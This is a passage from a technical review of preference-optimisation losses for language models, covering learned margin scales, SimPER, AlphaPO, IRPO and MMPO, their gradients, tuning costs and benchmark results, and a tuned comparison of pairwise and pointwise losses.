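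The data alone cannot determine q for each prompt, since 22,112 of the 22,756 training prompts have only one distinct pair. Khorasani and colleagues therefore learn it from pilot models in these steps:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups, with q fixed at 1.
2. Measure the gap on every pair with the pilot that did not train on its prompt.
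3. Train a small network to predict q from a summary of the prompt, so that it minimises the loss on those gaps. A penalty discourages values far from 1.
4. Freeze the network and train the final policy.

This procedure favours a larger q where the pilots fall short of the margin. In an earlier attempt, Khorasani and colleagues trained the scale and the policy together. The average q reached 1.99, almost its upper limit, because most pairs were below their margins and a larger q lowers the loss on those pairs.

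Their best version also divides each log-ratio by the response's length, as LN-DPO does. It sets β by multiplying the DPO value of 0.05 by the median response length of 364.5 tokens, which gives 18.2. The next table gives win rates against a DPO model on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge.

| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
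|---|---|---|
| DPO with margin k | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| SimPO | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Margin k and learned q | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Length-normalised, margin k, q = 1 | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Length-normalised, margin k, learned q | 68.0% | 65.3% |

On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the last version had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, against 17.8% with q fixed at 1, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. On the older HelpSteer2 data, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with that version scored 64.7%, close to SimPO's 63.0%.

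Each result comes from one training run, and the confidence intervals account only for the choice of prompts. The paper's results for γ-PO (Sun and colleagues, 2025) give an idea of how much two runs can differ. γ-PO shifts the margin of each pair slightly, but with the settings that Khorasani and colleagues used, the shifts must be smaller than 0.0001, so the loss was practically the same as DPO's. Even so, its win rate against DPO on the 1-billion-parameter model was 47.3% on the smaller set of prompts and 54.6% on the larger one, where the 95% interval excluded 50%. A lead of five points over DPO may therefore be luck, but the length-normalised method's lead of 15 points is much larger. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the learned scale won 57.7% against q = 1, which is encouraging but would take more runs to confirm.

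It is also unclear what the scale measures. An earlier version trained the network to predict how much annotators disagreed on a prompt. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with actual disagreement, yet the resulting policy beat DPO in 54.4% of cases, using the 1-billion-parameter model and 800 prompts. This is close to the 55.9% achieved by the newer version without length normalisation. Khorasani and colleagues say that a useful scale does not show that the method has recovered annotator noise.

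For the 8-billion-parameter model, the pilots took 1,133 updates in total and the final policy took 150, so the pilots used enough compute for seven more full-length DPO runs. Khorasani and colleagues list nine combinations of margin strength and learning rate for their own method but no search for DPO, which used a β of 0.05. A DPO model tuned with the same total compute might have been a stronger baseline.

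They also reran two methods that adapt β. MixDPO, which Imai and colleagues proposed in 2026, treats β as uncertain. It averages the probability of the observed preference over random draws of β and learns the distribution's centre and spread. Its win rate against DPO was 48.1% on the 800 prompts. But the learning rate for the distribution was so low that 150 updates could change the typical β by only about 1.5%, so the experiment barely tested learning β.

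β-DPO collapsed, with a win rate of 8.7% and answers more than twice as long as DPO's. This is not a fair test of the published method either. Khorasani and colleagues applied α to Δ itself and not to β₀Δ. Their α of 0.2 was therefore equivalent to 4 in the original formula, twice the highest value that its developers had tried.

### Whether the new constants save runs

The rules pull in different directions.

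| Method | Adjustment | Constants in the method |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Higher β when the batch's average gap is large | β₀, α, ρ |
| ε-DPO | Lower β when the pair's gap is large | Starting β, ε |
| AlphaDPO | Larger margin when the pair's gap is large | β, γ, α |
| RMiPO | Smaller margin when Δpmi is large | β, γ_min, γ_max |
| Uncertainty-normalised margins | Larger margin for stronger preferences, less steep loss where pilots fall short | β, strength of the margin, limits on q, penalty on q |

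β-DPO and ε-DPO both report gains over DPO although they move β in opposite directions. AlphaDPO and RMiPO both report gains over SimPO although one widens the margin for well-separated pairs and the other narrows it. The measurements differ, so this is not a strict contradiction. It does make it less likely that the gains come from the reasons given for each rule.

The argument for these methods is that they replace one sensitive constant with two or three insensitive ones, but this doesn't save runs if a developer still tunes the new constants. The next table extends the earlier count of tuning runs to the adaptive methods, again with four learning rates, and includes DPO and SimPO for comparison. The figures for the two methods that adapt DPO's β assume 8 hours per run.

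| Method | Combinations per learning rate | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMiPO | 1 | 4 | 110 |
| DPO | 3 | 12 | 380 |
| ε-DPO | 3 | 12 | 380 |
| SimPO | 12 | 48 | 1,190 |
| β-DPO | 24 | 96 | 3,070 |
| AlphaDPO | 24 | 96 | 3,840 |

Only RMiPO needs fewer runs than DPO, because its developers fixed all its constants. A developer can also fix β in DPO, at 0.01 for example, and then DPO takes four runs too. An adaptive method saves tuning only if its default settings come closer than DPO's to the best achievable result on a new model or dataset.

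To test this, a researcher would choose the defaults on one model and dataset, apply them unchanged to several others, and measure how far each method falls below its best setting on each one. Mahadik and colleagues measured regret for DPO this way. None of the papers on these adaptive methods reports such a test. RMiPO comes closest, since it uses the same constants on four starting models. However, all four were trained on UltraFeedback for the main comparison, and the bounds came from a search on the same prompts.

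Results are not obviously less sensitive to the new constants than to the ones they replace. On Mistral-Instruct, changing RMiPO's bounds changed the win rate by 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues found that removing SimPO's margin altogether lowered the same model's win rate by 1.2 points. The evidence is better for the scale network of Khorasani and colleagues. Removing the penalty on q and the step that centres its values changed the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on 800 prompts by less than a point, so those two choices probably need no tuning.

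For a developer with four or five runs, RMiPO at its default settings is a reasonable alternative to SimPO, since it takes little more compute per run and only its learning rate needs tuning. Comparing it with a run of SimPO with γ fixed near 1.1 would show whether the adaptive margin helps.

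## Objectives with no constant to tune

The adaptive methods still have constants to set, though some have usable defaults. SimPER (Xiao et al., ICLR 2025) has none in its loss. It uses no β, margin or reference model, and trains directly on the perplexity of the two responses in each preference pair.

### The loss and its gradient

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity(y | x) = exp(−log π(y | x) / |y|)

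A perplexity of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from three equally likely ones. The inverse of the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the quantity P(y) in ORPO's loss. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more probable responses. The SimPER loss for one pair is

L = P(y_r) − P(y_c)

Suppose the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.9 per token and the rejected one −1.1. Their perplexities are 2.46 and 3.00, their inverse perplexities are 0.407 and 0.333, and the loss is −0.074. The loss cannot fall below −1, and reaching −1 would require a probability of 1 for every token of the chosen response.

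With a(y) as the average log-probability, P(y) is e^a(y), so the gradient of P is P times the gradient of a. The gradient of the loss is therefore

∇L = −P(y_c) × ∇a(y_c) + P(y_r) × ∇a(y_r)

SimPO multiplies both parts by the same weight, which depends on the gap between the responses. SimPER weights each response by its own inverse perplexity.

| Average log-probability | Weight in SimPER |
|---|---|
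| −0.5 | 0.607 |
| −1.1 | 0.333 |
| −2 | 0.135 |
| −3 | 0.050 |
| −5 | 0.007 |

The push on a rejected response therefore weakens as the response becomes less likely. If training lowers the rejected response in the example from −1.1 to −3, its weight falls to 15% of the starting value. The push does not weaken this way in unlikelihood training, which reduced a summarising model to producing strings of repeated words.

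The push on an unlikely chosen response is weak for the same reason. A chosen response at −3 has about an eighth of the weight of one at −0.9, so the model learns least from the chosen responses it rates least likely. This helps if those responses are garbled or mislabelled, but hurts if they contain what the model most needs to learn.

SimPER puts no sigmoid around the difference, so its loss is the sum of one part for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. This makes it a pointwise loss, like KTO. Shuffling the rejected responses among the pairs, while keeping each with its own prompt, would not change the average loss over the dataset. SimPER could also train on single responses with a thumbs up or down, although Xiao and colleagues used it only on pairs.

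SimPER also treats disagreement between raters differently from DPO. If a share p of people prefer the first of two responses, the average loss is (2p − 1) × (P(y₂) − P(y₁)). An even split gives a gradient of zero, so both responses keep the probabilities the starting model gave them. With any majority, the loss is lowest when the preferred response is as probable as possible and the other has a probability of zero. The optimum is therefore the same for a majority of 51% as for one of 99%, though plain gradient descent moves towards it about 50 times more slowly with 51%. DPO's optimum reproduces the share of votes. The SimPER loss has no term that sets how far the policy should move, so that depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

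### Whether SimPER protects the chosen response

Xiao and colleagues argue that SimPER reduces likelihood displacement because its gradients are better balanced. They write the gradients of DPO and SimPO in terms of probabilities, where the term for the rejected response can become very large. That asymmetry disappears when the gradients are written in terms of log-probabilities, so the real change in SimPER is that it weights the chosen and rejected responses separately.

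The condition for displacement shows what these weights do. With g_c and g_r now as the gradients of the two average log-probabilities, a small SimPER step raises the chosen response if

g_c·g_r / ‖g_c‖² < P(y_c) / P(y_r)

For SimPO, the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side was 1.6 in the earlier numerical example, so SimPO would lower the chosen response's probability. SimPER would also lower it at first, but would start to raise it once the chosen response led by 0.47 in log-probability per token, since e^0.47 is 1.6. If the rejected response leads by 0.5 instead, the right-hand side is 0.61, and displacement is more likely than under SimPO. SimPER therefore protects against displacement more as the model learns to separate a pair, and least on the pairs the model ranks incorrectly.

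The two policies from the earlier discussion of displacement are a useful test. Policy A made the chosen response more probable, while policy B made both responses less probable. The chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 160.

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| SimPO loss, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.103 | 1.029 | 0.990 |
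| SimPER loss | −0.046 | −0.064 | −0.064 |

SimPO ranks policy B higher because its average gap is wider. SimPER ranks the two policies equally, which improves on SimPO but does not rule out displacement.

In practice, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell less during training with SimPER than with SimPO, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew more. Xiao and colleagues found this on a Mistral and a Llama 3 model, with SimPO run at several values of its constants. On held-out text, the most common perplexity with SimPER was about 1 lower than with SimPO on Mistral-Base and about 2 lower on Llama-3-Base. Since SimPER trains on perplexity, this confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the answers.

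### The total variation theorem

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for SimPER's performance. According to their theorem, minimising the SimPER loss approximately minimises the total variation distance between the policy π and π_chosen, the distribution that the chosen responses come from. This distance is half the sum, over all possible responses, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Supervised fine-tuning instead minimises the KL divergence KL(π_chosen ‖ π). Xiao and colleagues conclude that SimPER concentrates on the best responses, while fine-tuning spreads probability over all the chosen responses, including rare ones.

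The proof first removes the length averaging, so P(y) becomes π(y | x), the probability of the whole response. It ends with the chain

π(y_r | x) − π(y_c | x) ≥ −π(y_c | x) ≥ total variation distance

The last step cannot be right, since a distance is never negative and −π(y_c | x) is never positive. The cause is an earlier line that drops a constant of 1. With the constant restored and an average taken over chosen responses, the inequality is

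total variation distance ≤ 1 − E[π(y_c | x)]

This is true because the distance equals 1 minus the overlap of the two distributions, and the overlap is at least the average probability on the right. The constant can be left out because it does not affect the gradient.

A more serious problem is that the bound already holds for the chosen response alone, and adding the rejected response's probability, π(y_r | x), only makes it looser. The theorem therefore gives no reason to lower the probability of rejected responses.

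Minimising the bound is also different from minimising the distance. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, which make up 60% and 40% of the chosen responses. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a distance of zero and a bound of 0.48. A policy that always gives the first answer has a distance of 0.4 and a bound of 0.4, so it has the lower loss. Without length averaging, SimPER does therefore concentrate on the most common answer, but this is because the loss is linear in probability, and the total variation distance does not explain it. The example also contradicts the paper's claim that SimPER and supervised fine-tuning have the same optimum in theory.

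The bound is practically vacuous for responses of realistic length. A response with a log-probability of −220 has a probability of about 10^−96, so the right-hand side stays at almost exactly 1 regardless of training. The theorem omits the length averaging that makes the loss usable.

### Results against tuned methods

The main comparison covers four starting models, each then trained on either UltraFeedback pairs or new responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

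| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| SimPER | 22.4% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 48.5% |

SimPER scored highest on all four models. Its 0.9-point lead on Mistral-Base is within the noise, but its leads of 3.2 to 5.7 points on the other three are harder to attribute to the choice of test prompts. However, the DPO and SimPO scores on both Mistral models and Llama-3-Instruct match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, so the comparison is probably between new SimPER runs and older runs of the other methods. A difference in software or the judge could explain part of the gap.

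The methods again scored almost the same on MT-Bench. SimPER was never more than 0.2 points above SimPO, and Llama-3-Instruct scored 8.2 after SimPER training, compared with 8.1 before any preference training.

SimPER did best relative to DPO and SimPO in mathematics. These are scores on GSM8K.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.8% | 35.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
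| SimPO | 22.2% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| KTO | 38.5% | 38.8% | 39.0% | 57.0% |
| CPO | 33.1% | 38.7% | 46.9% | 67.4% |
| SLiC | 33.7% | 39.7% | 48.8% | 66.6% |
| SimPER | 33.0% | 40.1% | 51.0% | 68.6% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute SimPER's gain over SimPO to a smaller fall in the likelihood of chosen responses, which in mathematics are often the correct solutions. The other methods' scores support this explanation. The part of SimPER's objective that covers chosen responses has much the same effect as the supervised term in SLiC and CPO, which also scored well, while DPO and SimPO have the lowest scores in the table. SimPER leads SLiC and CPO by at most 4.1 points, and on Mistral-Base SLiC, CPO and KTO all scored higher than SimPER, some slightly and some clearly.

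SimPER's average rank among seven methods, across ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and truthfulness, was between 1.3 and 2.0 on the four models. The ranking for Mistral-Instruct is doubtful because the published scores for DPO and SimPO are identical to two decimal places on four of the ten tests, including GSM8K. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match so exactly, so at least one set of numbers is probably a copying error.

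The ablations used the two Base models.

| Version | IFEval, Mistral | GSM8K, Mistral | TruthfulQA, Mistral | IFEval, Llama-3 | GSM8K, Llama-3 | TruthfulQA, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPER | 15.8 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 41.8 | 51.0 | 62.6 |
| No length normalisation | 1.7 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 36.3 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| With a reference model | 16.3 | 26.9 | 43.6 | 36.7 | 45.2 | 50.8 |

(The Mistral score of 31.9 on GSM8K should be the same as the 33.0 in the main results. The paper gives both.)

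Without length normalisation, the loss uses the probability of the whole response, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic once the log-probability falls below about −103. If the log-probability averages −1 per token, every response longer than 103 tokens would contribute nothing. UltraFeedback responses average 305 tokens, so training would depend almost entirely on the few very short ones, and Adam would scale their tiny gradients up towards normal step sizes. This could explain the collapse on IFEval.

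Adding a reference model lowered most scores, though it slightly raised a few, such as IFEval on Mistral. If the reference model is added as a per-token ratio, as in LN-DPO, both responses start with a weight of exactly 1, however likely they are. The drop might then come as much from losing SimPER's weighting as from the reference model itself. Neither ablation tests the exponential that turns the average log-probability into an inverse perplexity, although this is the main difference between SimPER and simply maximising the gap.

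### A constant fixed at one

A loss can have no constants because its designer removed them or because the designer fixed them at a convenient value. In SimPER, one such value is easy to find. Raising the inverse perplexity to a power k gives a family of losses:

L = −(P(y_c)^k − P(y_r)^k) / k

SimPER is the member of the family with k = 1. As k approaches zero, the loss approaches −(a(y_c) − a(y_r)), the negative of SimPO's average gap. The gradient weights each response by P^k, so k controls how quickly the weight shrinks as P falls, much as the β inside the sigmoid does in DPO. The table uses the pair from the start of the section.

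| k | Weight of chosen at −0.9 | Weight of rejected at −1.1 | Weight of rejected at −3 | Share of rejected weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.577 | 0.223 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.407 | 0.333 | 0.050 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.002 | 2% |

Adam largely cancels the overall size of the weights, but not the differences in weight between responses, so these objectives differ in practice. There is no obvious reason why 1 would be best for every model and dataset. SimPER also gives the chosen and rejected parts equal weight, and a developer could vary that ratio too.

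Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, tuned an exponent of this kind. AlphaPO, which is unrelated to AlphaDPO, replaces SimPO's reward with

r(y) = β × (1 − P(y)^(−α)) / α

and keeps SimPO's logistic loss and margin. When α approaches zero, the reward becomes β log P(y), which is SimPO's. When α is −1, it becomes β × (P(y) − 1). The constant −1 cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the AlphaPO loss is

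L = −log σ(β(P(y_c) − P(y_r)) − γ)

The expression inside the inner brackets is SimPER's loss with the sign reversed. The power k is therefore −α, and the two methods share a reward but differ in the function applied to it. This distinction disappears when β is very small, because P(y_c) − P(y_r) is always between −1 and 1 and the sigmoid's weight then hardly changes between pairs. With γ at zero and β at 0.1, the weight drops only from 0.500 to 0.493 as P(y_c) − P(y_r) grows from 0 to 0.3. With β at 10, it drops to 0.047. SimPER is thus the limit of AlphaPO with α at −1 and β close to zero, apart from an overall factor that Adam cancels. It fixes α and β, and makes AlphaPO's third constant, γ, irrelevant.

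Gupta and colleagues found that a slightly positive α gave the best AlpacaEval 2 results on the Mistral model, with similar results on the other models. Scores dropped on both sides of that value, more steeply on the negative side, where SimPER's α lies. Tuning α raised the length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-Instruct from SimPO's 42.1% to 45.4%. With pairs from a stronger reward model, the win rate rose from 51.7% to 53.0%.

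This is a reason to doubt that k = 1 is optimal, but it does not show that SimPER would improve with another value. AlphaPO has a margin, and the same margin is harder to reach at α = −1, where the reward difference in the example pair is 0.074β, compared with 0.2β at α near zero. If β and γ stayed fixed as α changed, the margin put negative values at a disadvantage that would not apply to SimPER, which has no margin. Gupta and colleagues also found that training changed the gap and the chosen likelihood less at α = −2 and α = 2 than near zero, which would fit the small fall in chosen likelihood under SimPER.

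The best reply to the objection is that most users need a good default and do not care whether a better value exists. Every loss involves arbitrary choices of form. DPO could have an exponent too, but nobody counts its absence as a hidden constant. On this view, the number of constants matters less than how much performance a developer loses by not tuning them. The evidence on this point is better for SimPER than for the adaptive methods, because the same loss did well on base and instruction-tuned models from two families and on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic-HH.

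*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that LG used SimPER, the method of Xiao and colleagues, in the preference stage of its EXAONE Deep models, which have 2.4, 7.8 and 32 billion parameters. That stage used 20,000 examples and came between supervised fine-tuning on 1.6 million examples and reinforcement learning on 10,000. The models performed well for their size, which is evidence that SimPER is practical at 32 billion parameters. It doesn't show that SimPER beats other losses at that size, because the other two stages could also account for the performance.

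The fair comparison for SimPER, as for the adaptive methods, is with other losses at fixed settings. Xiao and colleagues compared it only with tuned versions of the other methods. This is a harder test for SimPER, but it does not show how much of the same tuning effort another loss could save with good defaults.

SimPER still tuned the learning rate, searching over four values. Skipping that search would be risky because the loss doesn't limit how far the policy moves.

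### IRPO and its learned margin

Two later methods, both published at the EACL conference in March 2026, are intended to reduce tuning in other ways. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), short for implicit policy regularized preference optimization, replaces SimPO's margin with the output of a second model. It keeps β but adds no constants beyond DPO's.

The derivation imagines two unknown policies: π_w, which produced the chosen responses, and π_l, which produced the rejected ones. IRPO uses π_w as the reference in the RLHF objective, because it should be better than the starting model, and subtracts β log π_l(y | x) from the reward to discourage responses typical of the rejected set. The algebra of DPO then gives the loss

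L = −log σ(β(D − M))

M = log(π_w(y_c | x) / π_l(y_c | x)) − log(π_w(y_r | x) / π_l(y_r | x))

Nobody can compute these ratios directly, so Jang and colleagues train a classifier, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability q that a response comes from the chosen set. For a perfect discriminator, logit(q) equals log(π_w/π_l), so M is logit(q) for the chosen response minus logit(q) for the rejected one. If q is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one, M is 1.386 + 0.847, or about 2.23.

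Despite its name, IRPO does not keep the policy close to π_w. Collecting the terms of its objective gives

E[r(x, y) + β log(π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))] + β × entropy(π)

where the entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The penalty on π_l has turned the KL term into a ratio. Nonsense that is equally improbable under both policies has a ratio of 1 and incurs no penalty, whereas a KL penalty towards π_w alone would rule it out. IRPO therefore relies on a short run and a low learning rate to preserve fluent text, as SimPO does.

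A second version divides both the log-probabilities and the logits by response length, which makes the margin very small. For responses of 200 and 160 tokens, the logits above give 0.0069 + 0.0053, or 0.012, and with β at 2.5 the margin is 0.03. The fixed margins that work well in SimPO are between 0.3 and 1.6. To reach 0.3, the discriminator's confidence would have to be about 99.998% for both responses. At lower confidence, length-normalised IRPO is close to SimPO with no margin.

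Jang and colleagues tested IRPO on four sets of models and data, again measuring length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows results with pairs labelled by a stronger reward model.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 25.4% | 39.0% | 46.6% |
| SimPO | 21.8% | 32.8% | 43.5% | 50.7% |
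| IRPO | 12.9% | 28.1% | 40.0% | 48.3% |
| IRPO, length-normalised | 17.8% | 28.0% | 41.3% | 52.3% |

The length-normalised version beat DPO by 2.3 to 5.7 points everywhere but lost to SimPO on three of the four. On Mistral-Base it was 4.0 points behind, close to the 4.7 points that Meng and colleagues lost by setting SimPO's margin to zero on that model. This fits the idea that the learned margin does little. A run of SimPO with γ at zero would have tested it, but the search for SimPO started at 0.3. (SimPER also scored below DPO in these experiments, a result that the next section compares with others.)

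Jang and colleagues report gains of up to 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 over methods with the same number of constants. The largest gain is in raw win rate on Mistral-Instruct, where the version without length normalisation scored 38.1% against DPO's 22.7%, with answers twice as long. After length control, its lead is 2.7 points. On Arena-Hard, the ranking of the two versions is mostly reversed, and the length-normalised version scored below DPO in both Llama settings (28.3% against 32.8%, and 33.9% against 36.0%). A developer therefore has to choose a version, and this choice acts like another constant with two values.

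The discriminator also takes compute. One IRPO run took 3.7 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, compared with 2.0 for DPO and 1.5 for SimPO. Jang and colleagues multiply these times by the number of hyperparameter combinations for each loss, excluding learning rates, and get 11 hours for IRPO, 27 for SimPO and 6 for DPO. IRPO therefore takes less compute than a full SimPO search but nearly twice as much as DPO. They used the policy's learning rate for the discriminator rather than searching for a separate one. They varied the discriminator's size and schedule, training a 1-billion-parameter model alongside the Llama policies and a 7-billion-parameter model beforehand for Mistral.

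### MMPO and a loss that cancels

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2026) introduced MMPO. Its main claimed advantage is that results hardly depend on β, although it has two constants, β and a reward margin r_ε, which is one more than DPO has.

The method gives each response a score s, the sum of its log-probability under the policy and a fixed reward. The reward is r_ε + β log π_ref(y_c | x) for the chosen response and 0.1 + β log π_ref(y_r | x) for the rejected one, rescaled so that all rewards in a batch lie between about 0 and 1. The loss is

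L = −log(e^(s_c) + e^(s_r)) − log σ(s_c − s_r)

The first term comes from maximum marginal likelihood, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach a good outcome. Here the sum covers only the two responses in the pair. Its gradient raises both, weighting the chosen response by σ(s_c − s_r) and the rejected one by σ(s_r − s_c). The second term resembles DPO and favours the chosen response.

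The two terms largely cancel. By the definition of the sigmoid,

log σ(s_c − s_r) = s_c − log(e^(s_c) + e^(s_r))

Substituting this into the loss leaves

L = −s_c = −log π(y_c | x) − (a reward that does not depend on the policy)

For example, log-probabilities of −220 and −200 with rewards of 0.7 and 0.4 give scores of −219.3 and −199.6. The first term is then 199.6, the second is 19.7, and they add up to 219.3. The published code computes these two terms, so its gradient is that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. The rejected response, β, r_ε and the reference model have no effect on training.

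This explains the stability better than Najafi and Fyshe's suggestion that it comes from rescaling rewards within a batch. Two runs with different β should differ only by random variation. Najafi and Fyshe nevertheless searched eleven values of r_ε and four of β. MMPO is therefore free of constants in a sense its designers did not intend, but it is not a preference optimisation method.

Because of the cancellation, removing the rescaling should change nothing, yet in that ablation Najafi and Fyshe report a slightly higher win rate and lower accuracy on general tests. Unless the code for that run differed from the published version, this difference measures how much their results vary by chance.

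Removing the second term instead produces a different loss, which mostly trains on whichever response has the higher score. In the example above, that is the rejected response, which gets a weight of almost exactly 1. The paper's theorem that the first term favours chosen responses assumes that they already score higher, which is often false when the chosen response is longer. The loss without the second term also had a slightly higher win rate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from imitating the responses in the dataset, many of them from stronger models, regardless of which one the label prefers.

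The main results compare each trained model with its own starting point on AlpacaEval 2. The win rates are length-controlled and averaged over two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the highest win rate over five epochs and three values of β, and that checkpoint's average accuracy on ten language tests.

| Starting model | MMPO win rate | DPO win rate | MMPO accuracy | DPO accuracy |
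|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 68.1% | 16.3% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 67.5% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67.3% | 51.5% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.4% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 57.4% |

DPO training made the smallest model much worse than its starting point, with a win rate of 16.3%. The likely cause is a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for all the model's weights, a thousand times the rate that the Tülu 3 team used for its 8-billion-parameter model. Najafi and Fyshe chose this rate, like the other settings, by how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs correctly, which was a poor guide to answer quality in earlier experiments. Supervised fine-tuning tolerates high learning rates far better than DPO does. On the 8-billion-parameter model they tested, they selected a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO and trained only a small set of added weights, and DPO did better than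 MMPO on both measures.

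## Whether the objective matters once every method is tuned

Most comparisons of preference losses come from papers that propose one of them, and the proposed loss often gets a larger search or a newer run than its competitors. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), who were not promoting a loss of their own, tuned each of eight losses in the same training pipeline and compared the best results in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*.

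### Eight losses in one pipeline

Of the eight objectives, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, which means their preference terms depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, which means they push each score separately. In the table, r_c and r_r are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and P is the inverse perplexity.

| Pointwise loss | Formula |
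|---|---|
| Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) | −log σ(βr_c) − ½ log σ(−βr_c) − ½ log σ(−βr_r) |
| Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) | −log σ(r_c − r_r) + (r_c − 1/(2β))² + (r_r + 1/(2β))² |
| Anchored preference optimisation (APO-Zero) | σ(βr_r) − σ(βr_c) |
| Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) | −log P(y_c) − log(1 − P(y_r)) |

Cal-DPO mixes pairwise and pointwise terms. Its first term depends on the gap between the two responses, and its two squared terms set a separate target for each response. Gorbatovski and colleagues count it as pointwise.

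ORPO and ASFT normally include a supervised term and train in a single stage. To compare them with the other methods on equal terms, Gorbatovski and colleagues removed that term and ran SFT first. In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. ASFT rose only from 14.5% to 16.4%. Running SFT first but keeping the supervised term gave 13.4% for ORPO and 11.4% for ASFT, so the gain came from dropping the term. Meng and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance when they added a supervised term to SimPO.

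For the main comparison, base models from the Llama and Mistral families went through SFT on UltraChat, about 208,000 synthetic conversations, and then one epoch on about 61,000 UltraFeedback preference pairs. Two Qwen 2.5 models had the same training on mathematics data. The plan was to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. The whole project took 651 GPU-days on A100s.

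The hyperparameter searches were not quite equal. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the search left out the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO, and used a single rate for SimPO with γ fixed at half of β. The published grids contain 67 runs in total for the four pairwise losses and 112 for the four pointwise ones, so a larger search can't explain the pairwise losses' lead on that model.

| Loss | Kind | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 14B, maths |
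|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
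| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

The first two columns of scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two are average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise losses are within 1.4 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so these results give no reason to prefer one over another. The worst pairwise loss is 3.6 points above the best pointwise one. Mistral 7B gave the same ordering, but some pairwise and pointwise losses were much closer, with SimPO (pairwise) at 23.1% and Cal-DPO (pointwise) at 22.5%. On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat the human-written summaries about nine times in ten with nearly every loss, and a pointwise loss, APO-Zero, scored highest.

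In mathematics, the two groups' scores overlap at 7 billion parameters and separate at 14 billion. These tests do not use a judging model, so a judge's preferences cannot fully explain the difference. The groups separate mainly on harder problems. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model scored highest with Cal-DPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the division into pairwise and pointwise methods by comparing it with every other way to split the eight methods into two groups of four. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it gave one group the largest lead of all 70 possible splits, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can produce. The result was the same on AlpacaEval 2 with and without length control, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. These four measurements are of the same eight models, so they are weaker evidence than four separate confirmations.

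At 3 billion parameters the results were mixed. The p-value was again 0.014 for both the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, but 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate and 0.44 for MT-Bench. The average difference in length-controlled win rate was only half a point.

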